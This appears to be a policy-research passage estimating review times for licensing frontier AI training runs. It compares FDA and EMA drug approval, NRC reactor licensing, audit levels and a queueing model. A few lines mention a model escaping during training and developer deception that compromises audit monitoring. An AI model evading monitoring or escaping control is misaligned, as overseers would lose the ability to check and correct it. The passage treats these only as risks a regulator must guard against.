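The 1992 law introduced user fees and time targets together, so it is hard to tell which sped up the reviews. The fees paid for many more reviewers. GAO reports that the staff working on drug and biologic applications grew from about 1,300 full-time equivalents in fiscal 1993 to about 2,300 in 2001. Over the same period, the fees' share of spending on these reviews rose from 7% to nearly half. By fiscal 2025 it had reached about 77%, or $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion the review programme cost.

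Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) tried to isolate the effect of staffing on review times using 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. The long period helps because the FDA's staffing changed before 1992 as well as after. They found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff, and that the amount of money mattered much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003) reports that approvals would still have been taking around 24 months if staffing had stayed at its 1980 level. The benefit of extra staff appeared several years before the law passed, and the researchers found no clear effect of the law beyond staffing.

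Their figure can't hold at every staffing level. If it did, the 1,000 people added by 2001 would have cut reviews by 33 months, which is more than the median review time in 1993. The two counts of staff may not cover the same people, but the benefit of each new reviewer presumably shrinks as reviews get shorter. A licensing body with ten reviewers would gain much more from adding ten more than one with a thousand would.

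*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a survey of the research, describes work by Olson that linked heavier FDA workloads to longer reviews, even after the fees began.

Deadlines do have their own effect, though, on the timing of individual decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) compared decisions before and after the FDA had time limits with consequences attached. Under the deadlines, approvals piled up just before the due date, which extra staff alone would not cause. Drugs approved in that last rush also had more safety problems later.

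The FDA's typical approval times have barely changed in nearly a decade, despite new technology and rising fees. The median was 8.0 months for priority drugs and 11.7 for standard ones in fiscal 2016, and 8.0 and 12.0 in 2025. The 2025 figures equal the targets for new drugs plus the 60-day filing period. That match is partly luck, because the medians also include reformulated drugs, whose review clocks start earlier. Still, it looks as though the fees brought reviews down to the target, and the FDA has since used the time it is allowed. If training licences had a review deadline, most reviews would probably last until then.

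Reviewing a new drug takes an average of 7,849 staff hours, or nearly four person-years, according to the FDA's figures. About 45 people working full time could put in those hours in a month, but the review would take longer because specialists need to read each other's findings and wait for answers from the company, and some of the work has to happen in order. The FDA received 75 applications for new drugs and biologics in fiscal 2025, whereas an agency with only five to ten frontier developers to oversee could put a large team on each application.

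A regulator that has the money to hire reviewers may still struggle to find them. The FDA's agreement with industry requires it to fill 352 new review posts by 2027, but it filled 100 in fiscal 2024 and only 24 in fiscal 2025. So far this hasn't delayed decisions on new drugs past their deadlines, though by the end of fiscal 2025 the agency had decided only 22 of that year's applications. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 keeps the same review targets and reserves money to restore staff to about the 2025 level.

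Although fees help pay for the FDA's drug reviewers, the law also requires the agency to keep up its own spending on drug review. GAO found that food safety, medical devices and other work received a smaller share of the budget as a result. CAISI could similarly have fewer resources for testing finished models if it had deadlines for processing training applications but none for testing.

### One review for many countries

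In the European Union, a company can apply once to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for permission to sell a drug in every member state. The agency's committee for human medicines includes a member from each country, and two of them lead the assessment with teams from their national regulators. The committee has 210 days to give its opinion.

Those 210 days are active review time. By day 120 the committee sends the company a list of questions, and the clock stops until the answers arrive, usually for up to three months. If problems remain at day 180, the committee can stop the clock again, often for about a month. After the committee gives its opinion, the European Commission has up to 67 days to turn it into a decision that binds all member states.

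Without clock stops, the two stages take at most 277 days, or about nine months. With stops of three months and one month, the total is 397 days, nearly double the advertised 210. The FDA's twelve-month target for a standard new drug is about a month shorter, but it covers only the first review cycle.

The European regulator formally pauses its review while the applicant responds, whereas the American regulator sends a letter and begins a new cycle once the applicant has responded. Neither counts the applicant's time as its own, which is defensible because a regulator can't control how fast a company answers. But a developer planning a training run would need to know the total of 397 days, and the 210 days of the regulator's own time would be of little help. A statute could require the regulator to publish both figures.

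Europe's example is encouraging for anyone who wants an international body to license training, because twenty-seven countries share one scientific review instead of each doing their own. But after the experts give their advice, a political institution makes the decision, and that step alone can take more than twice as long as the FDA's whole review of a first human trial. An AI body that needed its member governments to confirm each decision could face a similar delay, even if its reviewers worked quickly.

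The two agencies also differ in their attitude to risk. The review that covers Olson's work describes a study by Tafuri and colleagues, who interviewed regulators at both agencies about drugs on which they had reached different decisions. The regulators attributed some of the disagreement to the FDA's greater willingness to take risks to get drugs to patients sooner. An international body would have to agree on how cautious to be before it could set a timetable.

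### Where the drug model fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell, who know the drug system well (Carpenter also led the studies of staffing and deadlines), doubt that it would transfer easily to frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before some further activity, then uses the results to decide whether to allow it. The tests and the veto support each other, because a firm that needs approval has to test in the way the regulator wants. By this definition, a training licence would be approval regulation only if the developer had to run required tests first, rather than just submit paperwork. Those tests would presumably be on its previous model or on smaller trial runs.

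The drug system relies on several conditions that AI doesn't meet, or doesn't yet. A drug's molecule is the same for every patient, so the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of them. Developers and their customers keep changing an AI model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and each change can alter its risks. After each change, a regulator would have to judge how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

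Drug reviewers also have large samples and known harms. They can estimate how often a drug damages the liver because trials record it and doctors understand what follows. Regulators of frontier AI may be unable to estimate the probability of the harms they can name, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red-teaming with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

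Enforcement would be harder for AI than for drugs. It is hard to test and sell a drug in secret because hospitals, insurers and professional bodies would notice. A developer could more easily keep quiet about a new model, although a very large training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that the company renting out the computers might detect it. The developer could also move abroad. The paper concludes that the greatest obstacles are enforcement and, perhaps most of all, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

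Carpenter and Ezell argue that the main cost of the drug system lies in the experiments a company must run before it applies, and that the regulator's decision costs much less. A ten-month review comes after years of trials. If training licences worked the same way, the tests needed to qualify would delay a run more than the regulator's review, whether that took 30 days or 90. A developer could do some of these tests in advance, while it was still using its previous model, but a rule that required new experiments for each run could add months before the review began.

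Their account of incentives suggests one way to shorten review. A drug company expects to apply again and again, so it has good reason to behave well, and a good reputation with the regulator can shorten the expected wait. Frontier developers would also apply repeatedly, because they have a new model every few months. The FDA has also saved time by accepting early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, in place of evidence of longer survival. An AI regulator might similarly accept results from a small run as evidence about a large one, but only if researchers could show that the small run predicted the large one, which nobody has done for the most dangerous behaviour.

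Approving first and testing later also saves time, but its record is poor. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A training run would be over long before anyone noticed a delay like that. A regulator that gave quick permission on condition that the developer test the model at certain checkpoints would need to make the run stop automatically if the developer missed a test.

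The drug system took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale but gave it no veto over new ones. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works became compulsory only in 1962. Each step depended on progress in pharmacology, statistics and trial design. Carpenter and Ezell therefore suggest starting with lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, and learning from them. They also insist that none of the obstacles they describe is necessarily permanent. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval regulation and recommends that governments seriously consider it, but it too describes groundwork they should do before applying it to frontier models.

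Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning by degrees could fail against the worst AI risks, which might leave no chance to recover and write better rules. A government that took those risks seriously could license training before the science was ready. It would then have to choose a review period while knowing far less about what goes wrong in training than the FDA knows about drugs, and the FDA's 30-day review of a first human trial would be a poor basis for that choice.

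## How long does reactor licensing take, and where does the time go?

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it builds a nuclear reactor, and again before it runs one. The NRC decides whether to allow construction before the plant exists, much as a regulator would decide on a training licence before the model exists. The NRC also publishes dates for most steps of its reviews, so we can see how long those steps take.

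### Permits, licences and design approvals

A construction permit allows a company to build a plant at a particular site. The company needs a separate operating licence before it can load fuel (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). Some companies apply for a combined licence, which covers both. The construction permit is the nearest equivalent of a training licence, and the operating licence resembles a release review.

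A design certification approves a reactor design independently of any site. The NRC issues it as a regulation, so later applicants can rely on it without reopening the design. NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* reports that the agency has extended the life of these certifications from 15 years to 40. A standard design approval is only a finding by NRC staff that a design meets the agency's requirements. Applicants can rely on that too, but it doesn't ensure that the commission will license the plant, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves NuScale uprated SMR design* (2025).

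### The steps of a review

Most reviews begin with voluntary, informal talks that can last for years. A company describes its design to NRC staff and may seek early approval of reports on single topics, such as how it models an accident.

NRC staff first check that the company's application is complete, a step called the acceptance review. Two reviews then run side by side. In the safety review, engineers examine the company's analysis of the plant, run some analyses themselves and send the company questions. In the environmental review, other staff assess the effects on the site and its surroundings, and for a large project they publish a draft for public comment. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, may comment on the safety findings. The commissioners then hold a hearing and vote. For a construction permit, this hearing is mandatory even if nobody objects.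 Opponents can also force a contested hearing on particular issues.

The NRC scheduled 24 months to review the US460, a small reactor designed by NuScale, and a third of that time came after staff expected to have drafted their conclusions. Staff sorted the application's chapters by difficulty and allowed 8, 12 or 16 months for each, according to the NRC's project page. The full draft was due 16 months after acceptance, when the hardest chapters would be ready. The NRC then allowed three months for editing and managers' approval, three for the advisory committee and two for the final report.

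### Five reviews, and two more since the 2025 order

The planned and actual review times below come mostly from the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* page, and they run from the date the NRC accepted the application. The last column shows the applicant's total wait.

| Project | Permission | Planned staff review | Actual staff review | Application to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale US600 | Design certification | 42 months | within 42 months | 70 months (from acceptance) |
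| NuScale US460 | Standard design approval | 24 months | 22 months | 28 months |
| Kairos Hermes | Construction permit | 21 months | 18 months | 26 months |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | Construction permit | 14 months | 10 months | under 17 months |
| TerraPower Kemmerer | Construction permit | 27 months | 18 months | 23 months |
| TVA Clinch River | Construction permit | 17 months | 11 months | 17 months |
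| Long Mott | Construction permit | 18 months | just under 18 months | 19 months |

The NRC accepted the application for NuScale's first design, the US600, in March 2017 and finished its technical review in 2020. It then took more than two years to turn that review into a regulation, and certified the design in January 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Uprated NuScale SMR design gets US approval*.

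Modern Power Systems reports that NuScale's application involved sending the NRC over 12,000 pages, 14 single-topic reports and more than 2 million pages of supporting material for audits. The company spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour (about a thousand person-years) preparing all this. As with drugs, preparing the evidence seems to have cost much more than waiting for the decision.

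NuScale then raised the power of each reactor module from 50 to 77 megawatts and applied again in January 2023. The NRC took until July to accept the application and approved the revised design, the US460, in May 2025. The technical review took about half as long as the first, partly because staff already knew the earlier design. The total wait also fell because NuScale asked for a standard design approval this time, which needs no new regulation.

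Hermes is a low-power test reactor that Kairos Power is developing in Tennessee. Kairos applied for a permit on 29 September 2021 and received it on 14 December 2023. Review by managers and lawyers, followed by publication, took 104 days for the draft environmental statement and another 104 for the final one, according to the NRC's list of milestones. Some of that time overlapped with the safety review, so eliminating these steps would have saved less than the full 208 days. After the final environmental statement came out, Kairos waited 119 more days for a hearing, a vote and the permit, although nobody was contesting the application.

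Kairos soon applied to build two similar reactors, Hermes 2. Because staff reused the earlier review, they finished in ten months and used 43% fewer resources than planned. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an NRC director had put the saving at about 60% when the review ended. *A Milestone for Clean Energy and the NRC*, from the Breakthrough Institute, which favours reform, credits such savings to keeping one specialised team on a company's successive designs and not repeating settled work.

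TerraPower's Kemmerer plant in Wyoming, a sodium-cooled reactor, has the clearest record. NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) gives the dates:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | 28 March to 21 May 2024 | 54 |
| Safety review, with the environmental review alongside | 21 May 2024 to 28 November 2025 | 556 |
| Hearing, vote and permit | 28 November 2025 to 9 March 2026 | 101 |
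| Total | | 711 |

The NRC describes its review of TerraPower's application as an 18-month review that finished nine months early. That is accurate for the safety review, which took 78% of the total time. TerraPower waited over 23 months for its construction permit, which came five months before the original target of August 2026. ANS's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* also mentions years of talks before the application, which are not included in either the 18 or the 23 months.

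The NRC's table shows how far each review fell below its resource estimate, but not how many hours staff worked. For related work, the agency aims to review an application to renew an existing reactor's licence in under 14,000 hours, or about seven person-years. It also expects a general environmental statement for new reactors to save up to 40% of staff effort per application, or roughly 6,000 hours. That implies about 15,000 hours at present, presumably for the environmental review alone. Either figure is nearly twice the 7,849 hours that the FDA spends on a new drug.

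### The 2024 act and the 2025 order

Congress designed the ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, to make nuclear licensing faster and cheaper. Applicants pay for the NRC's work, and the act led the agency to cut its hourly rate for advanced reactors from $318 to $148. The act also gave the NRC new powers to hire and pay staff, and required it to develop quicker procedures for some combined licences and for very small reactors, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Regulatory Implementation Summary NRC Progress Under the ADVANCE Act* (2025).

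President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which directs the NRC to replace its non-binding schedules with fixed deadlines. These include 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor of any type, and 12 months for an application to keep running an existing reactor.

To enforce the deadlines, the order caps the hourly fees that the NRC can recover. If a review takes more work than the cap covers, the applicant doesn't pay for the extra hours. The NRC adopted fee caps in June 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026). The caps give the agency a financial reason to finish on time, but they could also discourage staff from pursuing a difficult safety question late in a review.

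The order's review clock starts with "the first required step in the regulatory process", so voluntary talks beforehand don't count. According to Mondaq's *Reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the clock can stop only if the applicant fails to do its part. This is stricter than European drug review, where the regulator routinely stops the clock for months while a company answers questions.

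The order also told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. One new rule, announced in October 2026, concerns contested hearings, which often took years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that hearings will start as soon as the NRC admits an issue for dispute, while staff are still reviewing the application. The agency aims to resolve most cases in about a year. It estimates that this overlap will save months, and says the standards for a licence stay the same.

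Other changes do reduce the amount of checking. The NRC has told the advisory committee to focus on novel and noteworthy issues, and in March 2026 it listed a planned rule called "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". In October the NRC made it easier for applicants to reuse safety authorisations from the Energy Department, which runs its own reactor pilot programme.

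### Reviews since the order

The NRC has issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026. The Kemmerer review had already been running for a year when the order came out. In July 2025 the NRC moved its target for that permit to the end of the year, but the hearing and vote delayed the permit more than two months past that target.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, applied in two parts in April and May 2025 to build a reactor at Clinch River. The NRC accepted the application on 9 July 2025 and had issued the permit by 30 September 2026. According to the agency, the review took 14 months and finished four months early (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026).

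The NRC's review of Long Mott, a planned plant with four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site, took almost exactly the 18 months allowed. The developer applied on 31 March 2025, and the NRC accepted the application on 12 May and issued the permit in the second week of November 2026. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that it had "delivered on the 18-month schedule", which is true counting from acceptance. If the "first required step" is the application, the review took 19 months and exceeded the limit.

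The event from which a review is timed will matter more as companies file in stages. The applicant for another project, at Palisades in Michigan, filed the first part of its application in December 2025 and can wait 18 months before filing the second. An application may also be unfinished when the NRC accepts it. Long Mott's developer sent eight supplements between August and December 2025, and the NRC still kept to its schedule.

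It is hard to say how much of the speed came from the order. Reviews were already getting shorter before the president signed it, and the NRC had finished its Hermes 2 review in ten months. The NRC approved the US460 six days after the order was signed. Clay Sell, chief executive of X-energy, which designed Long Mott's reactors, credited reforms by Congress over the past six years as well as efficient work by the NRC. Clinch River also had advantages, since TVA already held a permit certifying that the site was suitable and the reactor draws on an older design that the NRC had reviewed.

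These permits cover only construction, but the order's limit applies to applications to "construct and operate". Nobody has yet shown that the NRC can take a new design from application to permission to operate in 18 months. It is also too early to know whether the faster reviews missed anything, because none of the three plants is running.

Deadlines for formal applications may also have slowed other work. In early 2026, NRC staff finished reviewing two of X-energy's technical reports 12 and 24 days late because they had prioritized other licensing actions, according to the agency's status report. These delays were short, but the agency relies on such early reports to speed up formal reviews.

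### Independence and staffing

Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, reports Nieh's argument that soaring demand for electricity requires regulators to license reactors more quickly. Nieh says the recent permits show that the agency can be both fast and rigorous. Dow and X-energy have praised the review of Long Mott as thorough, but as applicants who had just received their permit, they had little reason to criticize it.

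Critics worry more about who controls the NRC than about how long licensing takes. Until 2025, the agency set safety standards without White House interference (Camacho 2026, *How the NRC lost its independence*). Since then, Trump has dismissed commissioner Chris Hanson and required the White House to review all the agency's draft rules. An administration official also told the agency to "rubber-stamp" designs that the Energy Department had already licensed.

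*The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private discussion of these events among former commissioners and senior staff. One participant said Hanson's removal had a chilling effect throughout the agency, and others feared that staff would stop expecting managers to back an unpopular safety finding. Another saw no immediate danger but thought today's decisions could cause problems later, after the people responsible had left government. One cited Japan as a warning, where engineers at the Fukushima plant's owner knew about the risk of a 16-metre tsunami and the regulator did nothing.

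Members of Congress have raised a related concern about the number of rule changes. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, they support efficient regulation but ask whether the NRC has assessed the combined effect on safety of 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations. According to opening remarks at the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) in May, capable applicants were already getting through licensing smoothly, and political interference threatened that success.

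The NRC is also losing staff. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found a net loss of about 500 people in two years, mostly through voluntary retirement. That is a large loss for an agency that expected to use about 2,280 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2026. In the first half of that year, it hired 17 people and lost 289. The agency has barely used the ADVANCE Act's staffing powers. It has awarded $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people but has not used its powers to hire directly or pay more.

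So far the agency has kept issuing permits on time despite these losses. That could mean it had more staff than it needed, or that experienced reviewers are handling applications they have known for years and their successors will struggle. Issuing permits on time also doesn't prove that reviews have withstood political pressure, since a review can be quick either because it is well organised or because staff have stopped asking awkward questions.

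Congress tried to protect the NRC. By law, commissioners serve fixed, staggered five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A body that licensed AI training would need such protections at least as much, since a few very large companies would be pressing it for quick answers. CAISI, as part of the Commerce Department, lacks these protections.

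### Is a reactor a good model for a training run?

Dow expects the Long Mott plant to run for 60 years, so its 19-month wait was about 2.7% of its expected life. The same share is two days for a model that is replaced after two and a half months, and ten days for a model that customers use for a year. By this measure, a reactor-length review would be absurd for a model. An 18-month review would span seven release cycles, and time horizons would grow 32-fold during it at the current rate measured by METR.

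But the share of a product's life that review takes up shows how burdensome the review is, not how much review the product needs. A dangerous model is no safer because its developer plans to replace it soon, and anyone who steals its weights can keep using them after it is replaced.

Delay also costs reactor companies less than the length of the wait suggests. Dow hasn't decided whether to build Long Mott, and if it does, construction could start later this decade. TVA hasn't announced a construction date for Clinch River. Both companies can use the review period to refine their designs and line up suppliers, and shortening the NRC's review by a few months might not bring either plant into service sooner. An AI developer with thousands of chips installed and ready would bear the cost of a delay from its first day.

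The reviews suggest that a regulator can work much faster once it knows an applicant. NuScale's second technical review and Kairos's second permit, for Hermes 2, each took little more than half as long as the first. Frontier developers would apply far more often than reactor companies, usually with the same data centres, security staff and stopping rules. But staff still spent ten months on Hermes 2, which is as long as four release cycles, so a training licence would need a larger cut in review time than any the NRC has achieved.

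This kind of review is harder to copy for AI training runs because it relies on established physics. NRC reviewers can calculate how hot a reactor's fuel will get if its cooling fails, and compare the answer with the temperature at which the fuel breaks down. X-energy coats each particle of its fuel in a shell that stays stable at very high temperatures. On that basis, it expects to need an emergency planning zone of only 400 metres, compared with 10 miles for a conventional reactor. Engineers can check that claim before construction starts. Reviewers of an AI training plan have no comparable theory to calculate from, and giving them 18 months would not change that.

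A reactor under construction also poses no radiation hazard until its owner loads the fuel. The NRC can therefore approve a preliminary design for construction and settle the remaining questions at the operating licence, before fuel is loaded. A model may be dangerous months before its developer asks to release it, so a training licence that copied the construction permit would postpone too many questions.

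## How long would a serious review of a training application take?

A regulator that already knew the developer would probably need about three months to review a training application, plus any time the application spent in a queue. It might take six weeks if everything went well, or nine months if everything went badly. There is no record of such reviews, so this estimate is based on drug and reactor licensing, outside tests of finished models and, in several parts, judgement alone.

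### What existing proposals say about timing

Most proposals for training licences don't say how long the review should take. One exception is the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), a draft bill from a Washington advocacy group, which Zvi Mowshowitz examined section by section in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*. Developers of the most worrying models would need separate permits for hardware, training, holding the model's weights and deployment. Three randomly chosen judges would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. The bill allows for the possibility that the agency lacks the capacity to manage this, a possibility Mowshowitz thinks it treats too casually. The Center for AI Policy's announcement of a new version (2025) described permits for deployment and gave no review time.

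The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with much stricter rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full draft. States would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which is less than developers used for many leading models of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. The draft gives states 120 days to gather their AI chips at declared sites and requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips after that, but its article on training sets no time limit for approving a run. The smallest run that needed approval would take about a week on 16 high-end chips, so even a quick review could last longer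 than the training.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a duty to notify the government of large training runs could grow into a duty to get its approval, but he doesn't estimate how long a review would take. He expects the extra burden on developers to be small because they already plan these runs at length and assess the risks. That may be true of preparing the application, but developers would also have to wait for a decision.

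Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would have developers publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator. If the evaluator didn't have enough time or access to do the job properly, a government agency could treat that as a violation and seek to stop the developer from deploying more models. Anthropic doesn't specify how much time would be enough, and it proposes no training licence or review period.

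The other recent American proposals concern release. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, analysed in Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), calls for a statutory time limit on government tests before release but does not say how long it should be. The executive order of 2 June asks developers to submit models for 30 days of voluntary testing. The White House reportedly cut that from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), so the 30-day period may reflect bargaining as much as evaluators' needs.

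The most useful published durations come from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, who describe four levels of audit for AI companies:

| Level of audit | Duration | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a small number of months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between written rules and actual practice |
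| Moderate | Months, at least | Negligence, and failures to follow the company's own rules in the areas examined | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years, with continuous access | Most concealment, including large secret runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

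An application to train a model consists largely of promises about what the developer's staff will do. A limited audit takes such promises mostly on trust, so a serious review would have to reach at least the moderate level. These durations are forecasts by people who want this kind of auditing to exist, and when they wrote, only the limited level had been tried, in early pilots.

### Seven tasks

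The reviewers' tasks depend on what the developer has to submit. The 2024 model bill would require the developer to state the model's maximum intended capabilities, explain why they are safe, give a theory that predicts how they will develop, and plan for what to do if the prediction fails. It would also require a computing budget, a schedule and protection against the model escaping during training. Belfield would have the developer put this kind of material into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Scher and colleagues would also have the developer submit all the training code and data.

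The table gives a low and a high duration in weeks for each task. Where the basis is "judgement", no published figure supports the number.

| Task | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | 1 | 6 | Low: judgement. High: the NRC's 42 days for the Long Mott reactors |
| Inspection of security | 3 | 13 | Low: METR's three weeks at Anthropic. High: the "months" that Brundage and colleagues give for a moderate audit, read as three |
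| Study of the capability forecast | 1 | 4 | Judgement |
| Tests on the previous model | 4 | 13 | Low: the 20 business days in the EU's code. High: a moderate audit, as above |
| Reading of the safety argument | 2 | 6 | Judgement |
| Questions and answers | 1 | 13 | Low: judgement, helped by the GPT-5.6 hold. High: the first pause in a European drug review |
| Decision by a board of several states | 1 | 10 | Low: judgement. High: the European Commission's 67 days for a drug |

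The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission needs six weeks or more to check that a reactor application is complete, because the application is very large and often the first of its kind. Frontier developers would apply repeatedly and could use a standard form, so a week seems achievable for checking theirs.

**Security.** METR's trial at Anthropic was much narrower than this inspection would be, but a larger team could examine the data centre, access to the weights and insider threats at the same time. The duration also depends on how strong an attacker the developer has to withstand. Belfield cites a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, and wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level, at which security would probably stop criminal gangs. Confirming protection against a hostile state would probably require help from intelligence agencies and might take more than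 13 weeks.

A reviewer could check a developer's forecast of a model's abilities fairly quickly if the developer planned to repeat its last run with more computing power. A new training method would take longer to study, but the extra time might not help much. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained, which is why they would regulate computation instead. The high figure of four weeks is a guess at when further study would stop being worthwhile.

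**Tests on the previous model.** The four-week minimum assumes evaluators can get the model with its safeguards removed, since they want to know the worst it could do. They should also test the developer's most capable model, which may be one it uses internally and has never released.

**The safety argument.** *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the lack of established methods as one obstacle to using safety arguments, and says regulators still have to build the capacity to review them. In two weeks, several specialists could read the argument and meet to discuss it. Six weeks would leave time to resolve a serious disagreement. The specialists would need the results of the other checks first, because the argument relies on them.

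The exchange of questions and answers during the GPT-5.6 hold took less than two weeks. A developer with chips ready to run would answer quickly, so a 13-week delay would be likely only if an answer required a new experiment.

**The decision.** Approval could take longer than the 10-week figure. In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would sit on an executive council that adopts proposals only by consensus, and either country's inspectors could refuse to approve a run. Either government could therefore hold up a rival indefinitely. The one-week figure depends on governments letting a technical body handle ordinary approvals and stepping in only when they object. The draft allows the council to delegate powers in this way, though its members would keep a veto.

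### The longest chain

Done one after another, these tasks would take between 13 and 65 weeks. But security inspectors, evaluators and forecasters can work at the same time, and they can do much of their work before the developer applies.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as security, governance and incident procedures, in depth once or twice a year, and do a shorter review for each new training run. Evaluators may also have tested the previous model before its release. The regulator would then only need to check what had changed, examine the forecast and read the safety argument.

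The next table adds up the longest sequence of steps for a developer that has been through these earlier checks. The middle column is a judgement about an ordinary application.

| Step, in order | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | 1 week | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Security update, forecast and extra tests, in parallel | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Reading of the safety argument | 2 | 3 | 6 |
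| Questions and answers | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Decision | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total for a known developer** | **6** | **13** | **39** |
| **Total for a new developer** | **9** | **18** | **48** |

For a new developer, the second step takes 4, 8 or 13 weeks, because the full security inspection and tests happen after it applies.

At METR's current doubling time, frontier time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.3 in 6 weeks, 1.8 in 13 weeks and 5.6 in 39 weeks. The model bill's 60 days, or about eight and a half weeks, would be tight but possible for a known developer and shorter than even the low estimate for a new one.

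In the slowest case for a known developer, the completeness check, the questions and the decision take 29 of the 39 weeks, though the regulator learns least per week during those steps. A legislature could therefore save far more time by shortening these steps than by rushing the people who examine the plan.

Early checks go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose certificates that lapse when something important changes. A developer that had moved its training to a new data centre, or built a much stronger internal model since the last tests, would need something closer to the full review.

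A developer could also apply before its chips were free, so that the review overlapped with its planning. But the earlier it applied, the older the evidence would be. A developer that applied three months before the end of its current run would have to rely on tests of its previous model, or of a partly trained checkpoint of the current one.

### How queues form

These totals assume that reviewers are free when the application arrives. Their availability depends on how many applications come in, how long each review takes and how many review teams the regulator has.

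Belfield expects five to ten companies to be capable of frontier runs, and each to start one or two a year. At the top of both ranges, the regulator would receive 20 applications a year. Suppose each one takes a team six weeks on average, the middle column's time for checking the plan and reading the safety argument. This leaves out the check that an application is complete, which other staff do, and the time a developer takes to answer questions, when the team can work on another application.

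Three teams could in theory complete 26 reviews a year, so they seem more than sufficient. But applications arrive at irregular intervals, and some take much longer than others. A standard model from queueing theory assumes that they arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews take less than the average and a few take far more. The average wait before work starts is then

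wait = P / (c/s − λ)

Here c is the number of teams, s is the average length of a review in weeks, and λ is the number of applications per week. P is the probability that every team is busy when an application arrives, and comes from a formula that the engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges.

With three teams, the probability P that an application has to wait is 0.60. The teams can finish 0.5 applications a week and receive 0.385, which leaves a margin of 0.115. The average wait is 0.60 / 0.115, or about 5.2 weeks. A fourth team reduces P to 0.26 and raises the margin to 0.282, so the average wait falls to about 0.9 weeks. Both averages include applications that don't wait. With three teams, those that do wait spend almost nine weeks in the queue.

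The wait is very sensitive to small changes:

| Applications a year and average work on each | Wait with 3 teams | Wait with 4 teams | Wait with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 applications, 6 weeks | 5.2 weeks | 0.9 weeks | 0.2 weeks |
| 20 applications, 7 weeks | 18.5 weeks | 2.1 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
| 24 applications, 6 weeks | 22.3 weeks | 2.0 weeks | 0.5 weeks |

If an agency with three teams makes its reviews more thorough by adding a week of work to each, without hiring anyone, the average wait grows by 13 weeks.

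The last row shows what might happen if a licence covered post-training as well as new pretraining runs. Five developers that each produced a model every two and a half months would submit 24 applications a year. Ten such developers would submit 48, and the regulator would need at least six teams to keep up.

The average wait with three teams would be roughly half as long as in the model if reviews all took about the same time, but longer than in the model if developers all applied when a new generation of chips arrived.

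With four teams, each would be free about 42% of the time. A budget office might consider that wasteful, but the regulator could use the time for the yearly security inspections and tests on existing models, and postpone them when an application arrived.

### Staff, money and secure computers

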